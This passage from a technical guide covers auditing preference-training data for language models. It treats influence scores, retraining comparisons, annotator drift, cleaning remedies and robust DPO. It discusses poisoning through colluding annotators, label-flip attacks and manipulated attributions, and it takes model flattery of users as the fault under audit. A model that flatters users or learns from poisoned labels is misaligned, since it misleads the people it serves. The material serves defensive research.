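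Suppose the first reward had counted for 37% more, so that the chance of choosing A rose to 60% instead of 50%. The figures below assume a learning rate of 1.5 in the second round and, for simplicity, that choosing B is always rewarded too.

| | Normal weight | Extra weight |
|---|---|---|
| Final probability of A if the second choice was A | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| Final probability of A if the second choice was B | 4.7% | 3.4% |
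| Average final probability if the learner chooses again | 50% | 58% |

Replay holds the second choice fixed, and the extra weight then lowers the final probability of A in both cases. This is because the learner updates more on a reward from an option it was less likely to choose. Once A becomes more likely, a reward from A has less effect and a reward from B has more. With steps this large, this change outweighs the initial increase in A's probability.

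With renewed collection, the extra weight also makes the learner more likely to choose A in the second round. This effect is much larger, so the average final probability of choosing A rises. An auditor who only replayed the record would wrongly conclude that the first reward had discouraged the learner from choosing A.

More replays would not solve the problem, because the record does not show how the environment would have responded to a different learner. Rege constructs pairs of environments that produce identical records and identical results under every possible replay, but different results when data are collected again.

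Under stricter conditions, logs are enough to estimate the result of renewed collection. The learner must affect later data only through its choice of action, and the auditor must know the probability of each choice and the learner's update rule. Any sequence of events that the altered learner could produce must also have been possible for the original one. The auditor must also be able to calculate the behaviour measure from the logs. The auditor can then make the estimate by giving more weight to records that the altered learner would have been more likely to produce.

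For preference data, the actions are the model's answers. The conditions fail if users change their questions in response to the model, or if annotators' standards change as they get used to its style. Even when the conditions hold, the weights can become unusable because a few records dominate the estimate. For example, if the altered model were 1% more likely to write each of the 1,000 answers in a record, that record would get a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000.

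Replay is more trustworthy when each update is small. Rege proves that, for the bandit, the gap between the two comparisons shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as neither option becomes almost certain. The auditor can also let the data change for only the next few rounds, then return to the original pattern of collection, and bound the resulting error. These are mathematical results about simple learners, so the size of the gap in a real preference-training project is unknown.

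### Records and fixed items

The company should record the date and guideline version of each label. It should also record what each rule change covered, so that the auditor can identify the 8% of items whose right answer is different. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026) requires this record for major changes and requires every label to link to its guideline version.

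The company can also use the 50 shared items suggested earlier for comparing annotators to tell which kind of change has occurred, by having annotators label them again every few months. If one person's labels change, that person's habits have probably changed. If everyone's labels change together, the likely cause is a new rule or shared working conditions. If labels on these items stay the same while labels on new items change, the inputs or the model that writes the answers has probably changed.

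Fifty items are enough to detect only large changes in one annotator's error rate. If the rate rises from 5% to 15%, the expected number of errors rises from 2.5 to 7.5, or about three standard errors. A rise to 10% would produce half that difference. A rule that affects 8% of items would apply to about four of the 50, so the company should add relevant items whenever it revises the guideline.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) shows how hard it can be to detect a real change in an annotator's labelling. Two annotators marked phrases they found annoying in research papers. One annotator's rate rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Of the 80 hidden repeats, this annotator changed only two to "annoying" and none the other way, which is too few to tell a real change from chance.

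Fixed items work especially well for AI judges, which have no memory of earlier rounds unless the company supplies it. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labelled items. Changes in the product under evaluation cannot affect these items, so any shift in their scores must come from the judge. When the judge changed from one Gemini model to another, the method attributed the shift to the judge in all 60 test runs.

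Checking for drift too often can cause false alarms. Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised an alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's own test works like a series of bets that the judge has changed, starting with a bankroll of 1. If nothing has changed, the bankroll has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks.

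The fixed items should resemble the real work. Zhang and Yang use about 200 judge calls to diagnose a new version before it scores anything important. In one of their tests, a new version of Gemma seemed 0.30 standard deviations stricter on specially chosen items but only 0.11 stricter on a broader set, where the difference could have been due to chance. The Mistral version that gave most research proposals the same score could still tell good code from bad.

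Companies should also save checkpoints after every training stage and at several points within each, along with the order of the data, the learning rates and the optimiser's settings. Companies that collect preferences in rounds should record which model version wrote each answer and how probable that answer was. Without those probabilities or a way to recompute them, an auditor can replay the data but cannot use the logs to estimate what collecting the preferences again would have produced.

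## Testing a suspicion by retraining and choosing a remedy

High influence scores, matching errors and sudden changes in labelling are grounds for suspicion. The auditor can test a suspicion by retraining the model without the suspected labels and checking whether the fault shrinks. Retraining takes far more computation than calculating influence scores, but it directly measures the labels' combined effect.

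### A matched comparison

Suppose the auditor suspects a cluster of annotators who supplied 600 of the 15,000 pairs, 400 of them on prompts where the user states a mistaken belief. The test has four steps:

1. Remove the 600 suspected labels and train the model five times, each time with a new random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. Train five more models, each without 600 randomly chosen labels from other annotators. Each random set has the same mix of prompts and dates as the suspected one, so it also contains 400 pairs with a mistaken belief.
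3. Measure the fault in all ten models on fresh prompts.
4. Compare the two averages with the variation between runs.

If the auditor compared the suspected set with 600 ordinary pairs, the models would also differ in how many mistaken beliefs their training data contained. The prompts need to be fresh because the auditor may have picked the suspected labels for their apparent harm on the trusted set. Removing those labels would then tend to improve results on that set even if some of them had appeared harmful only by chance.

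Say the models flatter the user on 12% of prompts after random removal and on 8% after removal of the suspected labels. Among models trained in the same way, the rate has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is

1.5 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 0.95 points

so the fall of 4 points is about 4.2 standard errors. Even allowing for the small number of runs, chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.3% of the time. The 95% range for the true fall is roughly 1.8 to 6.2 points.

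With one run per side, the same gap would be only 1.9 standard errors, and the auditor couldn't estimate the variation between runs. Detecting a fall of 1 point at three standard errors would take about 40 runs per side. Finding no difference with five runs per side doesn't clear the suspects, because the test could easily miss an effect of 1 or 2 points.

The number of prompts also limits the test's precision. A rate of 12% has a standard error of 2.3 points on 200 prompts and 0.7 on 2,000, and extra training runs do not reduce this error. Giving every model the same prompts cancels some of it. The auditor should also fix the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks convincing produces false alarms.

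A fall from 12% to 8% means removing these labels cuts the fault by a third. Other labels may be responsible for more or less than two-thirds of it, because the effects of different groups can overlap.

### Why the same data can produce different models

Because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order, Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. They define an example's influence as how removing it changes this distribution. The change could be measured by the difference in mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution would have to move to match the other.

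Which example looks most influential can depend on whether influence is measured by the change in the average prediction or by the change in variance across training runs. In a small regression, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. The researchers also found handwritten digits whose removal changed the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

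An auditor should report the result of every run as well as the average. Five models that each flatter on 8% of prompts have the same average as four that never flatter and one that flatters on 40%. The company will release only one model, so the two cases carry very different risks.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) measure influence with a hypothesis test. An observer has to work out from a model's behaviour whether it was trained with or without the suspected labels. The easier this is, the more influential the labels are. The paper proves that, when training consists of many similar steps, the task approaches telling apart two normal curves with the same spread. The influence is then the distance between the curves in standard deviations. In the flattery case it would be 4/1.5 ≈ 2.7, and an observer who saw one model would guess correctly about 91% of the time.

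The average effect of removing a training example is not always enough to decide whether to remove it. Panda and colleagues compare one example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1 points with another whose removal raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. Both removals have the same average effect. A company that plans to retrain once will probably gain more from removing the first, while one that trains many models and keeps the best should remove the second.

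Estimating these distributions by retraining could take hundreds of runs, so f-INE approximates them from one. After each pass through the data, it measures how closely the gradient of a test example matches the gradients of two batches, one with the suspected labels and one without. The less the two sets of measurements overlap, the higher the score. f-INE also trains a second model and subtracts its measurements to remove trends unrelated to the labels.

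Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on MNIST digits with 20% of the labels wrong, ranking the images by self-influence. f-INE was only 0.05% better than TracIn at finding the wrong labels. On average, it beat ordinary influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85%.

f-INE's gains were larger on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on data that included 50 instructions with answers biased against Joe Biden. f-INE placed over 60% of the biased examples in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS, a version of TracIn adapted to language models. The average relative variation in its scores between three training runs was also 64% lower over the whole dataset.

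This makes f-INE a good way to choose which labels to test. It does not replace the matched comparison, because it uses changes within one run as a stand-in for differences between runs.

### What the highest-scoring examples contain

Retraining can also test whether influence scores point to the right kind of example. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models with and without a chosen property in the data. They then selected test sentences that only the model trained on data with the property got right, so the removed text had probably made the difference. For each test sentence, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences had the property.

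Results depended heavily on the property. With the best method, 86% of the top ten examples had the property when it was the use of "there" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars". The figure was at most 51% for certain questions and for words such as "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts, it was 35% in a corpus of openly licensed text and 26% in Wikipedia. A simple word search found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, so searching is worth trying too when an auditor can describe the fault in a few words.

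Most of the other high-scoring sentences about grammar were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris but not France.

These indirect examples can affect the model. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study by Dai and colleagues of influential sentences that lacked the grammatical property under test. Removing these sentences lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. In an audit, a label could likewise contribute to flattery even though it is correct and unrelated to flattery. Removing it might improve the model, but that improvement would not be evidence that the annotator made a mistake.

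The filtering did not always remove what the model had learned. In the largest model, accuracy on words like "anymore" fell from 86% to 54%, but in the model trained on Wikipedia, accuracy on facts that Wikipedia supported fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The researchers used a single random seed, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

### Training on many random subsets

A matched comparison needs a suspected group. An auditor without one can train many models on random subsets of the data and work out which examples or annotators make the fault more likely.

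Retraining on random subsets can expose groups of labels that single removals miss. Suppose the fault appears whenever the training data contains at least one of eight coordinated labels. Removing any one of them from the full dataset changes nothing. In a random subset that includes each label with probability p, a given label makes the difference only if the other seven are absent, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. That is 0.8% when the subsets contain half the data, 21% when they contain a fifth and 48% when they contain a tenth. Real faults usually change more gradually, but small subsets still help because they are more likely to leave out the other coordinated labels.

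In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted 50 images in CIFAR-10 that made a classifier give a wrong answer. Removing up to half of the training data at random left this behaviour intact. It weakened only when the classifier was trained on smaller subsets.

| Design | What it estimates for each example | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
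| Datamodels | Effect of including it when a fixed share of the data is present | 300,000 for 50,000 photographs |
| Average marginal effects | Effect of adding it, averaged over several subset sizes | Proportional to k log N if only k of N examples matter |
| Data Shapley | Effect of adding it, with every subset size counted equally | 2ᴺ for exact values |

A datamodel predicts the outcome of training from a list of the examples that were present. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, use a simple sum:

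predicted margin = constant + sum of the weights of the examples in the subset

They trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and fitted a separate set of weights for each test image. Each classifier took 17 seconds to train, so training all of them would take about a week on a machine with eight processors. The same classifiers can be reused for every test image, which makes further questions much easier to answer.

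The weights also predicted the effects of removing deliberately chosen groups. For groups of 10 to 1,280 photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96, and on satellite images it was 0.90. For a fifth of the test images, removing 40 photographs chosen with datamodels was enough to cause a misclassification. The best of the other methods, which included influence functions and TracIn, needed more than 600. For half of the test images, mislabelling 35 photographs was enough to change the prediction, whereas removal took up to about 250.

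A datamodel describes the average result of a training recipe, so it cannot explain a quirk of one particular run. Its weights also depend on the size of the training subsets used to fit it. Ilyas and colleagues fitted datamodels using subsets of 10%, 20%, 50% and 75% of the training data, and found that each predicted the effects of some kinds of removal better than others.

Lin and colleagues vary the subset size. For each training run, they pick an inclusion probability from a list and include each example with that probability. An example's average marginal effect is the average change in behaviour from adding it to such a subset. A regression estimates all the effects at once and sets most of them to zero, so there can be fewer runs than examples. If the inclusion probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the average marginal effect equals the Shapley value. Each of the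 eight coordinated labels would have a Shapley value of one eighth of the fault.

The method can treat each person's data as one unit, which makes it especially useful for auditing annotators. In one test with data from 3,578 people, the researchers flipped labels in the data of ten of them. The method found 79% of the ten on average and flagged no one else. This took about 1,900 training runs. By the same formula, finding eight bad annotators among 500 would take about 1,150 runs, or eight days on one processor at ten minutes per run.

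The design also limits false accusations. For every real person, the researchers added an imaginary one with no data and randomly marked them as present or absent. Any apparent effect of an imaginary person must be due to chance. The auditor can therefore raise the threshold until so few imaginary people exceed it that most of the real people above it are probably true cases.

When there are many contributors, it helps to group them first. Lin and colleagues divided 300,000 reviewers into 300 groups by date and planted bad reviews in two of the groups. With 1,500 runs, the grouped design found 60% of the bad sources with almost no false alarms, while the ungrouped design had found none.

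These reductions in retraining runs all depend on only a few sources having a large effect. If 300 of 500 annotators share a preference for flattery, the number of runs needed rises sharply, and the regression may miss many of those annotators. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a reward model with real annotators.

### Removing, relabelling and reweighting

Once the auditor has confirmed that some labels contribute to the fault, the company can delete them, correct them or give them less weight. Deleting the photographs that Li and colleagues ranked as most harmful raised accuracy by up to 3.2 points, but pruning a dataset of preferences between summaries brought no clear gain.

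Flipping flagged labels automatically is risky unless most of the flags are right. In the earlier illustration of length bias, the auditor caught 492 of 984 biased labels but also flagged about 1,640 sound ones. Deleting all the flagged pairs would cut the share of biased labels from 6.6% to 3.8%. Flipping them would correct 492 labels but make about 1,640 sound ones wrong, raising the share of wrong labels to 14%.

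Yeh and Li compared the two remedies on their four datasets. The table shows the trained models' average rewards when the committee of six reward models did the flagging.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

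Removing the flagged pairs always worked better than flipping their labels, and flipping was worse than doing nothing on three of the four datasets. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many with poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from, so flipping the label doesn't help. Some of the flagged labels were also correct.

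How much to remove is less clear. Yeh and Li suggest 20% to 30%, but their results do not show a consistent best level. When they removed the UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest reward gap (the preferred answer's score minus the other's), every level from 10% to 40% gave a lower average score than no cleaning.

Relabelling by people is safer than flipping labels automatically, and influence scores can reduce the number of labels they need to check. In *INFFEED*, Banerjee, Sarkar and colleagues (2024) had a model label new text for tasks such as detecting hate speech. People then rechecked only the labels that harmed performance on a validation set, and the researchers retrained the model and repeated these steps until no harmful labels remained. People rechecked about one label in 1,000, and the final model performed almost as well as one trained entirely on human labels. The models were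 small language models of the BERT generation. The reduction in checking would probably be smaller if the label errors shared a bias with the validation set.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried replacing a label with the majority label among the training examples that most influenced it. This improved their classifiers by a few points, but it would be a poor remedy for a shared bias, because the most influential examples may well have the same error.

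Reweighting suits labels that remain in doubt. Suppose outside checkers think a label has a 30% chance of being wrong. The company can train on 0.7 times the loss for the original label plus 0.3 times the loss for the opposite one. The model then minimises the combined loss by giving the annotator's choice a probability of 70% instead of near certainty.

The company should test the new model on fresh examples of the fault and on ordinary tasks, whichever remedy it chooses. A correction can easily overshoot, as when Min and colleagues made their model better at recognising good short answers but worse at recognising good long ones.

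### Training that tolerates flipped preferences

A company can also leave the labels alone and change the training. If a known fraction ε of the labels are flipped at random, the following loss has the same average as the loss on clean labels:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) × loss for the given label − ε × loss for the opposite label ] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flips. This is the idea behind rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy labels. The method needs a good estimate of ε and becomes unstable as ε approaches one half.

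In Yeh and Li's tests, the noise-tolerant method rDPO did not remove the need for cleaning. Removing the pairs the committee had flagged improved rDPO's average score on all four datasets, but even then it scored lower than ordinary DPO on uncleaned data. This may be partly because the noise in these datasets was not simply random flipping.

Random flips are also the wrong model for colluders, who choose which labels to flip. In October 2026, a study designed a version of DPO for this case: Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, assume that the attacker flips at most K labels and that the defender does not know which. They represent each answer by a fixed list of numbers, its features, and use a model whose preferences are linear in those features. Flipping a label then always changes its gradient by

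β × (features of the preferred answer − features of the rejected answer)

where β is DPO's usual setting for how closely the model should stay to its starting point. The size of this change is the same whichever way the label points, so the defender can calculate it before training. One version of the method removes the K pairs with the largest possible change, and a softer version reduces their weight.

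The paper proves a limit on how far any K flips can push the trained model from one trained on clean data, but the proof does not show that the defence beats ordinary DPO. A defender can calculate a limit on the gradient error before any training. Without a defence, this limit is the sum of the K largest possible changes divided by the number of pairs. With trimming, the limit is larger because it also accounts for the good data that trimming discards.

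The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of 160,000 preference labels and measured how far the trained model's choices diverged from those of a model trained on clean labels. When they flipped the pairs with the largest possible change, removing those pairs reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less when the attacker chose flips to steer the model towards a particular target. In that case, a penalty that kept the parameters near their starting values left a divergence of 0.130, and adding removal lowered it to 0.118.

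With fewer flips, the loss of good data could outweigh the protection, so an audit that suspects 4% of the labels may gain nothing from this defence. The guarantee no longer applies if the defender sets K too low, and the model loses useful pairs if K is too high. The defence removes the pairs whose two answers differ most, which may be among the most informative. The guarantee covers only the linear model, and the paper's tests of other models are small and preliminary.

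### Rules that remove the incentive to lie

Some annotators may misreport their preferences because they care how the final model behaves. A learning method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others do.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In the worst case, one dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the paper's example, an annotator steers the model towards a different outcome by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody, including the annotator, cares about.

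A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. With k annotators, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or 10% for ten annotators. The proof builds on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Both kinds of rule can do badly, because one voter's favourite may be terrible for everyone else and the two fixed options may both be bad.

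Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of an answer and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five annotators give flattery weights of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If the last annotator reports 10 instead of 1, the mean rises from 0 to 1.8, but the median stays at 0. The method also allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the model that does best under pessimistic assumptions.

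The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more labels, provided those labels cover the full range of things the model might do. Guaranteeing the model's quality requires more labels per annotator. Leaving aside constants and the coverage of the data, one term in the error bound is k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators, d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per annotator. With 50 annotators and ten features, each annotator would need to supply about 25,000 labels to bring this term down to 1. The model may perform much better than the bound suggests, but 67 comparisons per annotator is far below that number.

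The method also assumes that preferences are linear in known features and that the model can adjust each feature independently. It aims to satisfy the annotators on average, so it treats a sincere taste for flattery as a preference to respect. If most annotators like flattery, the median will favour it.

### Evidence before action against a person

A matched comparison can show that a group's labels contribute to a fault, but not whether anyone intended it. It can rarely show whether one person's labels contribute. If an annotator's 67 labels raise the rate of flattery by 0.1 points and the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the auditor would need about 4,000 runs on each side of the comparison to detect the effect at three standard errors.

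False accusations are also common when few people are guilty. Suppose eight of 500 annotators are colluding, and a test catches 80% of colluders while wrongly flagging 1% of honest annotators. On average, it will flag about six colluders and five honest people. A second test with the same error rates would leave about five colluders and almost no honest people, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Two influence methods that use the same trusted set do not have independent errors. The errors are much closer to independent if the second test uses a new batch of items that outsiders label without knowing who is under suspicion.

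Sindlinger and colleagues warn that errors in influence scores could lead to "unwarranted blame". *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that someone who controls a model's training can also manipulate the scores. A company should therefore require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

| Action | Evidence to obtain first |
|---|---|
| Leave a group of labels out of the next model | A matched comparison in which the fault falls and ordinary performance does not |
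| Correct a label | Agreement among outsiders who have not seen it that it breaks the rule in force at the time |
| Give an annotator more training | More errors than colleagues made on the same items, in a blind check |
| Dismiss an annotator or withhold pay | A blind check, evidence of deliberate misconduct from outside the labels, and the annotator's own account |

Evidence from outside the labels might include several accounts controlled by one person, messages in which annotators agree on answers, or a log showing the use of forbidden software. Before relying on it, the auditor should rule out a faulty guideline, unusually hard assignments and errors in the company's own records. Even proof that an annotator used an AI assistant does not show that they intended to make the model flatter people.

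The annotator should see the disputed items and the guideline that applied to them, and have time to respond. Someone who did not run the audit should make the decision, preferably after judging a sample of the labels without knowing their scores. While the case is open, the company can keep the labels out of training without suspending the annotator.
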